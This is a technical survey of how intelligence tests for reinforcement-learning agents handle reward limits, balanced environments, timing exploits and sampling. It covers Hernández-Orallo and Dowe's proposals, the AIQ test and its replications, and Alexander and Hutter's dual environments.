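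Their three-button ball game, with rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for matching the ball, shows what the limit does to such a test. The first of these rewards comes in cycle 2, so the robot that always presses the first button has an expected total after n cycles of

V_n = ⅓ (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(n−1)) = ⅓ (1 − 1/2^(n−1)),

which tends to 1/3. After 10 cycles the robot already has 0.3327, so the rest of the test hardly matters.

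An agent that presses buttons at random has the same expected totals, so its score also rises as the test gets longer, from 0.167 after two cycles to 0.292 after four. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that a rising score should be a sign of learning.

The rise is a bigger problem when the rewards are equal and the test has a time limit. Suppose the game lasts for 1,000 presses and each correct press earns 1/1,000. A random agent fast enough to finish has an expected total of 0.333. An agent that never makes a mistake but has time for only 300 presses gets 0.3. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point with students who have half an hour to answer as many questions as they can. One gets 10 out of 15 right, another 18 out of 42, and a careful one 4 out of 5. A student who guesses 5,000 answers and gets 50 right has the highest total.

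Dividing the total reward by the number of cycles does not solve the problem. As with Hutter's convergence theorem, the limit on total reward keeps the average over n cycles at or below 1/n, so every agent's average is close to 0 in a long enough test.

Average reward still ranks two agents correctly if they are tested for the same number of cycles, but it can misrank them if the numbers differ. In the three-button game, a perfect agent, which always matches the ball, averages 0.100 after 10 cycles, and the one-button robot averages 0.033. After 100 cycles, the perfect agent's average falls to 0.010. If the tester stops the robot after 10 cycles and the perfect agent after 100, the robot scores three times as high. An anytime test has to allow such comparisons, because fast and slow agents complete different numbers of cycles in the same time.

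Reward can also run out before a good learner has learned, as it did for the agent that needed ten presses to work out this game. Such an agent scores like a random one in a short test because it hasn't learned yet, and in a long test because almost no reward remains to collect. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect this in most reward-bounded environments, because a program generally has to be longer to postpone a large part of the reward. They considered multiplying the score by a factor that falls with the number of cycles and rises with the complexity of the environment, but gave up on the idea because they saw no neutral way to choose the factor.

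Their last complaint, that the limit makes examinees hasty, matters most in a timed test, where time spent thinking leaves less time to collect reward. Υ doesn't take time into account, so an agent can think as long as it likes before each action, but a practical test must.

### Two conditions in place of the limit

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore drop the limit on total reward. Each reward can be anything from −1 to 1, and an agent's score in an environment is its average reward per cycle. Instead of the limit, they impose two conditions on the environments.

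An environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent's next n actions can still change its total reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define this for deterministic environments and suggest setting n to the number of cycles in the test. An agent may make an irreversible mistake, such as going through a door that locks behind it, as long as there is something to gain or lose on the other side. Reinforcement-learning research often makes the stronger assumption that an agent can reach any situation from any other. They reject this assumption because agents in real environments often get no second chance, and because agents that always get one can be greedy and careless without lasting harm.

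An environment must also be balanced, meaning that the expected total reward of an agent acting at random is 0. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's balanced version of the button game, one cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball and the third is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball earns 1, the button for the black ball −1 and the button for the empty cell 0. A tester can give an ape two bananas for a reward of 1, one for 0 and none for −1, so a negative reward doesn't require punishment.

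Four arrangements are equally likely: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black and white-black-empty. The first cell holds the white ball in two of them and never holds the black one, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2. Each of the other cells holds the white ball once and the black ball twice, so always pressing the second button, or always the third, averages −1/4. A random agent averages the mean of these three figures, which is 0.

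Negative rewards let us distinguish learning from merely collecting rewards. We can see this by comparing the two-ball game with a version of the one-ball game that gives one banana per correct press and has no limit on the total. The learner in the table presses at random 30 times and then makes no mistakes.

| Agent | Presses | One ball: total | One ball: average | Two balls: total | Two balls: average |
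|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Learner | 300 | 280 | 0.93 | 270 | 0.90 |

With one ball, a random agent that manages 300 presses collects 100 bananas, while a learner with time for 60 presses collects only 40. With two balls, the random agent's expected reward is zero however fast it presses.

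The learner has the higher average even with one ball, so much of the improvement comes from dropping the limit on total reward and using averages instead. Balancing also makes a random agent's expected score 0 in every environment. Without balancing, a random agent averages 0.5 in a one-ball game with two buttons and 0.33 with three, so an average of 0.4 is better than chance only in the three-button game. In balanced environments, any score above 0 is better than chance, and so is an average above 0 over many environments.

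Under Legg and Hutter's limit, including an environment that treats all agents alike can change the ratios between their scores. The common zero also prevents this, because a balanced environment that treats all agents alike must give them all 0, so including it shrinks every score in the same proportion. But the scale of rewards above zero still varies between balanced environments, because dividing all the rewards in one by 1,000 leaves it balanced.

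A positive score in one environment doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything. The robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, as much as the learner after 60 presses, because the white ball happens to favour that button. In two similar environments where the white ball favours the second or the third button, the robot averages −1/4. Over all three, the robot averages 0, while the learner still averages 0.50. Balancing removes the benefit of a fixed habit only if the test includes enough environments that reward different habits.

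Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's definition requires the random agent's expected total reward to be 0 only in the limit. This is too weak for a test that can stop at any time, since an environment might give every agent a reward of 1 in cycle 1 and −1 in cycle 1,000. Hernández-Orallo's version requires an expected total of 0 at every moment and for random agents of every speed.

### What the new conditions exclude

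Reward-sensitivity rules out every task that ends, such as a single game of chess followed by rewards of 0, or a puzzle that gives a single reward of 1 no matter when the agent solves it. Under the limit on total reward, these were the tasks that could be used to compare a fast learner with a slow one without weighting the cycles.

Some games stop meeting the condition before they are over. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of draughts, where a player can reach a position that loses whatever the next moves are. They suggest awarding points for holding out, so that losing in 45 moves scores higher than losing in 25. This meets the condition but changes the goal, because a player who risks a quick defeat for a small chance of winning now scores less if the attempt fails.

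Balance rules out environments where random agents average above or below 0, including most games against a competent opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered using 90 existing games written in a language for general game-playing competitions. A tester would have to run random agents on each game and adjust the scoring until the agents averaged 0.

Suppose a random player wins one game in 1,000 and loses the rest. If a win earns 1, a loss must earn −1/999 for the random player to average zero, since 0.001 × 1 − 0.999 × 1/999 = 0. A player who loses every game then averages about −0.001, and one who wins half of them averages just under 0.5. Balancing doesn't change the order of the players, which supports Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's view that it generally preserves the essence of an environment. But the test can hardly distinguish a player who is worse than random from a random one.

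### Stopping while ahead

Averaging also creates a loophole in timed tests. Under Legg and Hutter's limit, no reward is negative, so further actions can never lower the total. They can lower an average, however, so an agent can act at random, as fast as possible, until its average is positive, and then stop to preserve it.

Suppose each random action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Half the time the agent wins at once and stops with an average of 1. With probability 1/8 it is ahead for the first time after three actions, with an average of 1/3, and with probability 1/16 after five actions, with an average of 1/5. Its expected average is

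1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/16 × 1/5 + 5/128 × 1/7 + … = π/2 − 1,

where π is the number 3.14… and not an agent. This comes to about 0.57, and Hernández-Orallo gives a rounded figure of 0.58. The agent has learned nothing, but it scores far above the 0 that balancing was supposed to guarantee.

Hernández-Orallo's correction is an average with "diminishing history". If the agent has acted N times, most recently at time t, and the test stops at time τ, only the first N × t/τ rewards count, rounded down. Suppose an agent acts 10 times in the first minute and then stops. If the test ends at that moment, all 10 rewards count. If it ends after two minutes, only the first five count, and after ten minutes only the first one. If it ends any later, no rewards count and the score is 0.

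The rule counters the trick of stopping when ahead because it discards the latest rewards first. If an agent stops the first time its total reward is positive, its earlier rewards add up to 0 or less, so dropping the last reward leaves a score that is not positive. More generally, Hernández-Orallo proves that in every balanced environment, the score of a random agent acting at a constant rate tends to 0, whatever its stopping rule.

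The correction can also hurt agents that aren't trying to exploit the test. If a problem keeps getting harder, an agent might think about each action for as long as the test has lasted so far. Just before it acts, only about half of its rewards count, and the excluded half are the most recent, from when it knew most about the environment.

Agents can still score higher by choosing when to act. Waiting is better when the next action would probably lower the score by more than waiting would. Hernández-Orallo shows that no timing rule is best in every balanced environment, and accepts timing as part of the behaviour the test measures.

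Hernández-Orallo also compares scoring methods on 12 desirable properties, such as giving random agents a score near 0 and counting early and late actions equally. The total under Legg and Hutter's limit has five of these properties, and the corrected average in balanced environments has 11. The corrected average lacks only robustness against clever timing, which the total under the limit has. He chose the properties with timed tests in mind, so the result is of little use in judging Υ as a definition.

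### A finite test has a ceiling

Hibbard objects that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's measure uses a finite number of environments and so can't distinguish agents above some level. Suppose a test consists of 50 environments and two agents both get the highest possible average in each. They tie, even if one could also master far harder environments. Υ avoids such ties by including every computable environment, although it gives the hardest ones very little weight. Hibbard instead proposes an endless series of increasingly difficult sets of environments, in which an agent's score is the position in the series of the hardest set it can master.

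The objection applies directly to the version with a fixed sample. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's main proposal is an adaptive test, which starts with very simple environments and very little time. If the agent's average reward in an environment is r, the test multiplies the complexity level by 1 + r/2 for the next environment, so the test gets harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. Each environment also lasts 50% longer than the one before, and none appears twice. No fixed set of environments limits how hard the test can become, though any actual run ends after finitely many.

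However, an agent's final score is its average reward over all the environments, not the level it reached. Suppose one agent can handle environments up to complexity 10 and another up to complexity 20. Each will rise to its own level and then stay near it, perhaps alternating between rewards of 0.2 and −0.18, which multiply the level by 1.1 and 0.91. In a long test, both scores approach 0.01, although the second agent is handling much harder environments.

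Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't expect this to happen, because they think complex environments contain many simple patterns, so a capable agent could keep earning positive rewards at every level. They call this a hypothesis and don't prove it. If it is wrong, the level an agent reaches is more informative than its score, but they treat the level only as extra information about how the test went.

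### The 2011 tests on people and Q-learning

The prototypes use environments made of cells, and the agent's actions move it from one cell to another. Two characters called Good and Evil also travel through the cells, following the same repeating sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards where it goes, and Evil leaves negative ones. Because the two are otherwise alike, a random agent's expected total reward is 0.

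In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) first compared Q-learning with three other programs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. The other programs were a random agent, a "follower" that moves towards Good whenever Good is in a neighbouring cell, and an "oracle" that knows where Good will go next.

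After 10,000 steps in one environment with eight cells, the agents ranked as expected: the random agent's average reward was about 0, the follower's just under 0.5, Q-learning's about 0.625 and the oracle's about 0.83. In 300 other environments, Q-learning did worse as complexity increased, while complexity hardly affected the other three. The follower and the oracle have their strategy built in, so only Q-learning had to discover the pattern.

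In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues then gave the same kind of test to people. They recruited 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. Each person did seven exercises, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. Each exercise lasted 20 to 80 steps, and the team expected all 350 steps to take about 20 minutes. They also ran Q-learning on the same 20 tests.

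People saw coloured squares with neutral symbols for Good and Evil, and had to find out which was which. Arrows in green or red circles showed whether a reward was positive or negative. Neither the people nor Q-learning could raise their average reward by stopping, because the number of steps was fixed and speed didn't count.

| | Mean reward per step | Standard deviation | Correlation of reward with complexity |
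|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.26 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.44 |

People and Q-learning both scored clearly above zero, the expected score for random behaviour in every balanced environment. The difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.51), and neither did better or worse as the number of cells increased. But with only 20 people, the result doesn't show that the two are equally good at the task. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning.

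Q-learning also had more preparation than the people, who had only the instructions. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose its two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, or four billion steps in all. But the exercises were short for an algorithm that learns slowly. A test of 10,000 steps might have suited Q-learning better, but at four seconds a step it would have taken a person about 11 hours.

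Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the scores fail to reflect the real difference in intelligence between Q-learning and people, and that the tests are probably not general enough. They warn that a test that gives sensible results for people or for machines separately may still fail to measure both on one scale.

They mainly blame the choice of environments. A distribution that favours short programs mostly produces simple patterns, and even its complex environments rarely offer rich interaction. A year later, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) add in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that Good and Evil never reacted to the player and that the environments had no noise, so the number of possible situations was small enough for Q-learning to handle. The exercises were also unrelated, so people couldn't apply what they had learned in one to the next.

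These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of them. The researchers also judged the test by comparing its results with what they already believed about the systems. In a thesis on the same experiments, Insa Cabrera states the criterion explicitly, saying that the difference between two systems' scores should match the real difference that one expects. This check is sensible when everyone agrees which system is more intelligent, but it can't validate the test for two unfamiliar agents, because nobody knows in advance which should score higher.

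## The AIQ test: estimating the score from finite runs

The 2011 tests on people and Q-learning used small worlds of linked cells. In the same year, Legg and Veness built the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test, which is closer to the original definition because its environments are random programs in a general programming language. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* restates that definition with the "technical constraint" that the sum of rewards is finitely bounded, but the AIQ test drops this constraint.

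### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness generate random bits until they form a complete program, use that program as an environment, and repeat. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(-l), so sampling already gives shorter programs more weight. The agent's score is therefore the unweighted average of its results over the programs drawn.

This avoids computing Kolmogorov complexity. The C-test, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, needed more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. But the tester knows only the length of one program for each environment, not the length of the shortest.

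The reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight symbols are instructions for moving along a tape, raising or lowering the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness add an instruction that writes a random number, and a tenth symbol that marks the end of the program. If all ten symbols are equally likely, about 12% of programs have at least 20 symbols before the end marker (0.9^20), so fairly long programs have a noticeable share of the weight.

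The program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions in each cycle. The first number it writes is the reward, which the test converts to a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. In the standard version, every number the program reads or writes is an integer from 0 to 4. For example, the program `,+.#` reads the action, adds 1 and writes the result as the reward. Action 3 earns 100, and action 4 earns −100 because adding 1 to 4 wraps round to 0.

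Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, since no procedure can tell in general whether a slow program will ever finish. About 90% of programs pass. They also discard programs that lack an instruction to read or to write.

One extra bit decides whether to reverse the sign of every reward, so each environment has an equally likely twin. In the twin of `,+.#`, action 4 is the best and action 3 the worst. A random agent's expected score across the test is therefore 0, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had recommended, although its expected score in a single environment may not be. The same is true of any agent that ignores its rewards, because it behaves the same way in both twins and its gains in one cancel its losses in the other.

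### What replaces the limit on total reward

Legg and Veness drop the limit of 1 on total reward because they have no practical way to tell whether a program will stay within it. They could have added a counter that withholds any excess reward, but this would have spoiled most of the environments. With five reward values rescaled to 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, an environment could give at most four nonzero rewards.

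The AIQ test uses undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of cycles. Legg and Veness also considered geometric discounting, which would let the tester stop a run once the remaining reward was negligible. They decided against it because it gives the least weight to later cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

Legg and Veness's paper describes an agent's result in one environment as its total reward, but it plots the scores for runs of 1,000 to 100,000 cycles on a single scale from 35 to 60. An agent earning 50 per cycle would have a total of 50,000 in the shortest runs and 5 million in the longest, so the plotted scores must be averages per cycle. Ondřej Vadinský, who has studied the test in detail, writes the formula with an average in *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test* (2018).

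When runs have a fixed length, scores stay finite without a limit on total reward. If every reward is between −100 and 100, so is every average. All environments share this bound, but it applies to each reward separately, so no environment is excluded for giving rewards too often. The Two Coins Game, which Legg and Hutter's limit rules out, would be allowed.

As the runs get longer, AIQ approaches the agent's long-run average reward, where that exists, rather than Υ. A puzzle that gives a single reward of 100 adds only 0.001 to the average over 100,000 cycles, even though it can give the largest total reward allowed under Legg and Hutter's limit. AIQ therefore gives almost no weight to one-off achievements and mostly measures performance on tasks with a steady stream of rewards, which the limit excludes unless the rewards shrink or stop.

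The run length, n, also sets a time preference. Each cycle up to n has weight 1/n, and later cycles have weight 0. The fast learner F and the slow learner S tie after 640 cycles, so F ranks first in shorter runs and S in longer ones.

Combining the averages from runs of different lengths can reproduce many other time preferences. Suppose three cycles have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weighted score equals 1/6 of the average over one cycle, plus 1/3 of the average over two, plus 1/2 of the average over three. The same method works for any weights that sum to 1 and never increase. An agent with the higher average at every run length therefore scores higher under all such weights. If the order of the agents changes with run length, which one scores higher depends on the weights.

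### Reducing the sampling error

The score from a random sample of programs has sampling error. If an agent's results vary between programs with a standard deviation of 50, a sample of 10,000 programs gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1. Halving the interval requires 40,000 programs. At 100,000 cycles per program, even the smaller sample takes a billion cycles, so Legg and Veness look for ways to get more precision from each program.

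The most effective technique is stratified sampling, which makes the test about four times as efficient. It sorts programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contain, then draws more programs from the groups where results vary most. Each group's average is weighted by the group's true probability, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the score. In a test of one learning agent, the method cut the share of sampled programs with 10 symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%.

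A second method is to test both agents on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Testing two agents on the same programs can make the estimated difference between their scores much more precise than either score. If each score has a standard error of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 when the scores are independent. It falls to 0.22 when the agents take the same programs and their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

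Legg and Veness also ran every program with and without the reversed rewards. The two results largely cancelled for the random agent, but for the other agents, running both versions usually improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. Spreading the work over several processor cores made the test about ten times faster.

### Six agents and five run lengths

Legg and Veness tested six agents:

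- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning.
- Q(λ) is Q-learning that also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

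They searched for the best settings of each learning agent and used 10,000 samples per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. At 100,000 cycles the agents ranked as they expected. Random scored 0, followed in ascending order by Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. They show the scores only on a graph, with error bars showing approximate 95% confidence intervals.

In shorter runs, all the learning agents scored lower. Their order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which dropped in the ranking because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Attempts to modify it to do as well in short runs failed. Legg and Veness add that some of the more complicated agents may need more than 100,000 cycles to reach their highest scores. As with F and S, which agent ranks first depends on how long the test lasts.

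They then changed the reference machine slightly, trying 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of five, longer observations, and a different order of observation and reward on the tape. The results were qualitatively the same, though larger sets of symbols slowed learning. Discounting gave results consistent with shorter undiscounted runs, as expected if discounting amounts to averaging over run lengths.

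### Vadinský's replication

*Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. The table shows how far each agent's best score was above or below its best score in the original experiments, with confidence intervals.

| Cycles per run | Freq | Q(0) | Q(λ) | HLQ(λ) | MC-AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.5 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 1.8 |
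| 3,000 | 0.2 ± 0.6 | −0.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −0.1 ± 1.9 |
| 30,000 | −0.4 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.6 ± 1.7 |
| 100,000 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents' best scores were in the same order as in the original. At 100,000 cycles the four simpler agents all scored about one point lower, perhaps because the new programs were slightly harder. MC-AIXI's scores differed more, some higher and some lower, but Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it.

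When Vadinský changed the number of symbols, the order of the agents changed, contrary to the original results. Every agent except Freq scored lower with more symbols, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský used the same five configurations of each agent throughout and suggests that they may have been tuned too closely to the five-symbol version. If so, the new order partly reflects the tuning. Longer observations made little difference, except to MC-AIXI's place in the ranking.

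An agent's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Vadinský ran 840 configurations of MC-AIXI for 100,000 cycles each, and they averaged 47.5 overall. A group of 16 that planned only one cycle ahead, explored at a constant rate and used longer histories for prediction averaged 26.8. A group of 192 that planned further ahead, explored less over time and used the shortest history averaged 51.9. This 25-point gap is as wide as the whole scale on which Legg and Veness plotted their five learning agents. Kurek, in *Vyhodnocení agenta SARSA v testu algoritmického IQ*, likewise found that extreme settings can strongly affect the score of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning.

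An AIQ score therefore applies to an algorithm with particular settings. Vadinský compared each algorithm's best result at each run length. The best settings for 1,000 cycles may not be best for 100,000, so two points on one algorithm's curve may come from different agents in Legg and Hutter's sense. An algorithm that leads at every run length is guaranteed to lead under every non-increasing set of weights only if the settings stay the same across run lengths.

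Vadinský's published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. The test also finds only small differences between agents, which may mean that its environments aren't complex enough.

Newer algorithms show the same dependence on run length. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two deep-learning methods, vanilla policy gradient (VPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training time, but they differed widely in short runs. Q-learning had the best start, and PPO learned faster than VPG. Dvořák, in *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, found that two deep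 Q-learning agents scored near the top, with no statistically significant difference between them.

### What the random programs contain

Vadinský's *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test* examines a sample of 200,000 programs. About 17% always give random rewards, so every agent has an expected score of 0 in them. This alone keeps the highest possible AIQ below about 83. In another 34%, the reward always depends on the action in a trivial way, as in `,+.#`. Freq can do well in many of these without using observations, which probably helps explain why more sophisticated agents don't outscore it by a wider margin.

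Vadinský then cleaned up the programs and filtered out most of those with random rewards, which reduced their share to 4%. Compared with a sample that had only been cleaned up, the average score at 100,000 cycles rose by 8.7 points, although the agents had not improved. Cutting the share of useless programs from 17% to 4% would by itself raise a score of 50 to about 58. As with Υ, the ratio of an agent's score to the maximum therefore has no fixed meaning. Vadinský warns against directly comparing scores from the filtered and original versions.

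Random sampling also gives the most weight to the programs most likely to be sampled, regardless of how hard they are to solve. The thesis *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ* considers measuring difficulty by the Levin complexity of a solution, which combines the length of the program that solves a task with the logarithm of its running time. A long program with random rewards would then no longer count as difficult. Running time doesn't affect AIQ itself, because the test counts cycles rather than seconds, so MC-AIXI isn't penalized for its much heavier computation.

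### One language, one run length, one reward scale

The spacing of the rewards can also change a ranking. Suppose agent X always earns the second-highest reward, 50, while agent Y earns 100 in 70% of cycles and −100 in the rest. X averages 50 and Y averages 40. If the second-highest reward were 30, Y would lead, although neither agent had changed its behaviour. Legg and Hutter's definition has no fixed reward scale, because each environment can give any rational-valued rewards whose total stays within the limit.

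The experiments support the order Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI for well-tuned agents on five-symbol BF, with evenly spaced rewards and runs of 100,000 cycles. The first four keep this order in shorter runs. These results are useful evidence for agent developers, and they show that an ordinary choice of reference machine can give sensible results, even though *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective" in theory. But every variation so far has used some form of BF. Legg and Veness describe their result as one data point and call for tests on other reference machines.

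## Adding punishments: Alexander and Hutter's well-behaved environments

The AIQ test can give negative rewards without trouble because its runs end. In Legg and Hutter's definition, interactions never end and no reward is negative. Alexander and Hutter added punishments to this definition by letting each reward be any rational number from −1 to 1. They justified this by noting that Legg and Hutter had wanted the set of environments to be as large as possible. Alexander and Hutter kept the total reward undiscounted, so they needed a new way to state its limit.

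### Totals that never settle

If no reward is negative, the running total never falls, so an upper bound of 1 guarantees that it converges. With punishments, a bounded total may never converge. Suppose an environment gives a reward of (−1)^k in cycle k, whatever the agent does. The running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever, so it never converges and V does not exist for any agent. If Υ included this environment, every agent's score would be undefined.

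Alexander and Hutter therefore require separately that V exist. They call an environment well-behaved if it is computable and, for every agent, V exists and lies between −1 and 1.

This is an expected-value limit, and some odd environments satisfy it once punishments are allowed. Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin once, then gives a reward of (−1)^k in every cycle k if the coin lands heads and −(−1)^k if it lands tails. The expected reward is 0 in every cycle, so V is 0 and the environment is well-behaved, even though the running total never converges in any run. Such environments don't affect how agents rank, because they give every agent the same V.

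The new condition is also harder to enforce. Without punishments, a counter can withhold any reward that would take the total above 1. Keeping the running total between −1 and 1 is not enough once punishments are allowed, because it would still allow the (−1)^k environment, whose total never converges. Limiting the sum of the rewards' absolute values to 1 would guarantee convergence, but it would also exclude some well-behaved environments, such as a game in which the agent always loses 1 and then wins it back.

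### Why the condition covers every agent

The limit on total reward has to apply to every agent, not just those that behave sensibly. Suppose button A gives a reward of 1 the first time an agent presses it, and button B starts an endless series of rewards of −1. An agent that presses only A gets a total of 1. But an agent that presses B gets minus infinity, which would make its overall score minus infinity however well it did in other environments. If the signs were reversed, the total from B would be infinity, which is the problem the limit was meant to solve. Requiring a bounded total for every agent excludes both versions.

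### Changing the sign or subtracting 1

Changing the sign or subtracting 1 turns rewards between 0 and 1 into punishments between −1 and 0. A reward of 0.3 becomes −0.3 with the first method and −0.7 with the second. Changing the sign keeps an environment well-behaved, as the proof below shows, but subtracting 1 does not. For example, an environment that always gives a reward of 0 has a total of 0. After the subtraction it gives −1 in every cycle, and its total is minus infinity. The same happens to every well-behaved environment, because the expected total over n cycles falls by n.

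Subtracting 1 from each reward would be harmless if the discount weights summed to 1, because it would lower every agent's value by exactly 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses normalised discounting, so it can turn a reward minimiser into a maximiser by replacing each reward r with 1 − r. Without discounting, the new rewards would have infinite totals.

Even with discounting, subtracting 1 from each reward can change an agent's behaviour if the interaction can end. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study environments that may stop sending observations and rewards, which they interpret as the agent's death. They prove that death has the same value as receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if it can expect positive rewards by staying alive, and seeks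 death if all rewards are negative. For example, continuing is better than ending the interaction if the agent receives 0.3 per cycle, but after subtracting 1 it receives −0.7 per cycle and ending the interaction is better.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that changing the sign in such environments also affects how a program can approximate an agent's value. It can do so from below if no reward is negative, but typically only from above once the signs change. Alexander and Hutter's environments never stop, so neither complication affects their results.

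### Dual agents and dual environments

The dual of an agent π, written π′ here, acts as π would if every reward in the history had the opposite sign, so it treats punishments as rewards and vice versa. The dual of an environment μ, written μ′, is the same environment with the signs of all its rewards reversed.

For example, suppose μ has two buttons and only the first two presses count. The left button gives 1/2 and the right button gives −1/2. Agent π presses left first, then repeats its choice after a positive reward and switches after a negative one. In μ it presses left twice and gets a total of 1. In μ′ it loses 1/2, switches and gains 1/2, for a total of 0. The table also shows the totals for π's dual.

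| | μ | μ′ |
|---|---|---|
| π | 1 | 0 |
| π′ | 0 | −1 |

Replacing both the agent and the environment with their duals always reverses the sign of V. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any history and reverse the signs of its rewards. The probability that π′ and μ′ produce the reversed history equals the probability that π and μ produce the original.
2. The rewards in the two histories have opposite sums. After n cycles, the expected total of π′ in μ′ is therefore minus that of π in μ.
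3. Letting n grow gives V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ), and each side exists exactly when the other does.

Since the dual of π′ is π, it also follows that V(π, μ′) = −V(π′, μ). If μ is well-behaved, V(π′, μ) exists and lies between −1 and 1, because the definition covers every agent. The same is then true of V(π, μ′), so the dual of a well-behaved environment is also well-behaved.

### Opposite scores on a symmetric machine

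For an agent and its dual to have opposite overall scores, the reference machine must assign μ and μ′ the same complexity. Alexander and Hutter show how to build such a symmetric machine from any ordinary one. Every program starts with an extra bit, called POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. After NEG, it negates the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program, and then negates the rewards in the output. For every program that produces an environment, another program of the same length then produces its dual. The machine receives the program and the history as one string, so the construction also needs a code in which no encoded history is the ending of another. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* had already used an initial bit in this way for the AIQ test.

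On a symmetric machine, summing over all well-behaved environments gives

Υ(π′) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π′, μ)
= −Σ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ′)
= −Σ 2^(-K(μ′)) · V(π, μ′)
= −Υ(π)

The second line uses the result about duals, and the third uses the symmetry of the machine. The last step holds because the duals of all the well-behaved environments are the same environments in a different order.

That step depends on the common bound on V, because reordering an infinite sum of positive and negative terms can change its value. With the bound, each term's absolute value is at most its weight, 2^(-K). The weights sum to at most 1, so the sum converges absolutely and its value doesn't depend on the order of the terms.

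An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. For example, a robot that always presses the left button gets 1 in μ and −1 in μ′. In balanced environments, a random agent's expected reward is 0 in each environment. With a symmetric machine, the score is 0 only over all environments together, but this holds for every agent that ignores its rewards.

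### What the fixed zero adds and removes

The fixed zero gives ratios between scores a meaning they lacked in Legg and Hutter's version. If one agent scores half as high as another, its score is equivalent to an even chance of getting the other agent or one that ignores its rewards. In Legg and Hutter's version, an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 and takes half the total weight could turn scores of 0.02 and 0.01 into 0.51 and 0.505. On a symmetric machine, that environment's dual has the same weight and gives every agent −1, so the two cancel. If the pair takes half the total weight, the scores become 0.01 and 0.005, and the first is still twice the second.

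However, symmetry doesn't determine which agents score above zero. Suppose the first press of either button gives 1/4. Pressing the same button again then gives −1/2, and switching gives 1/2. The agent from the table repeats its first choice, for a total of −1/4. In the dual environment it receives −1/4, switches and loses another 1/2, for a total of −3/4. A version of Hibbard's machine with the POS and NEG bits can give each of these two environments a weight of 1/4 and leave almost nothing for the rest. The agent then scores about −1/4 and its dual about 1/4, although repeating a rewarded choice usually seems sensible.

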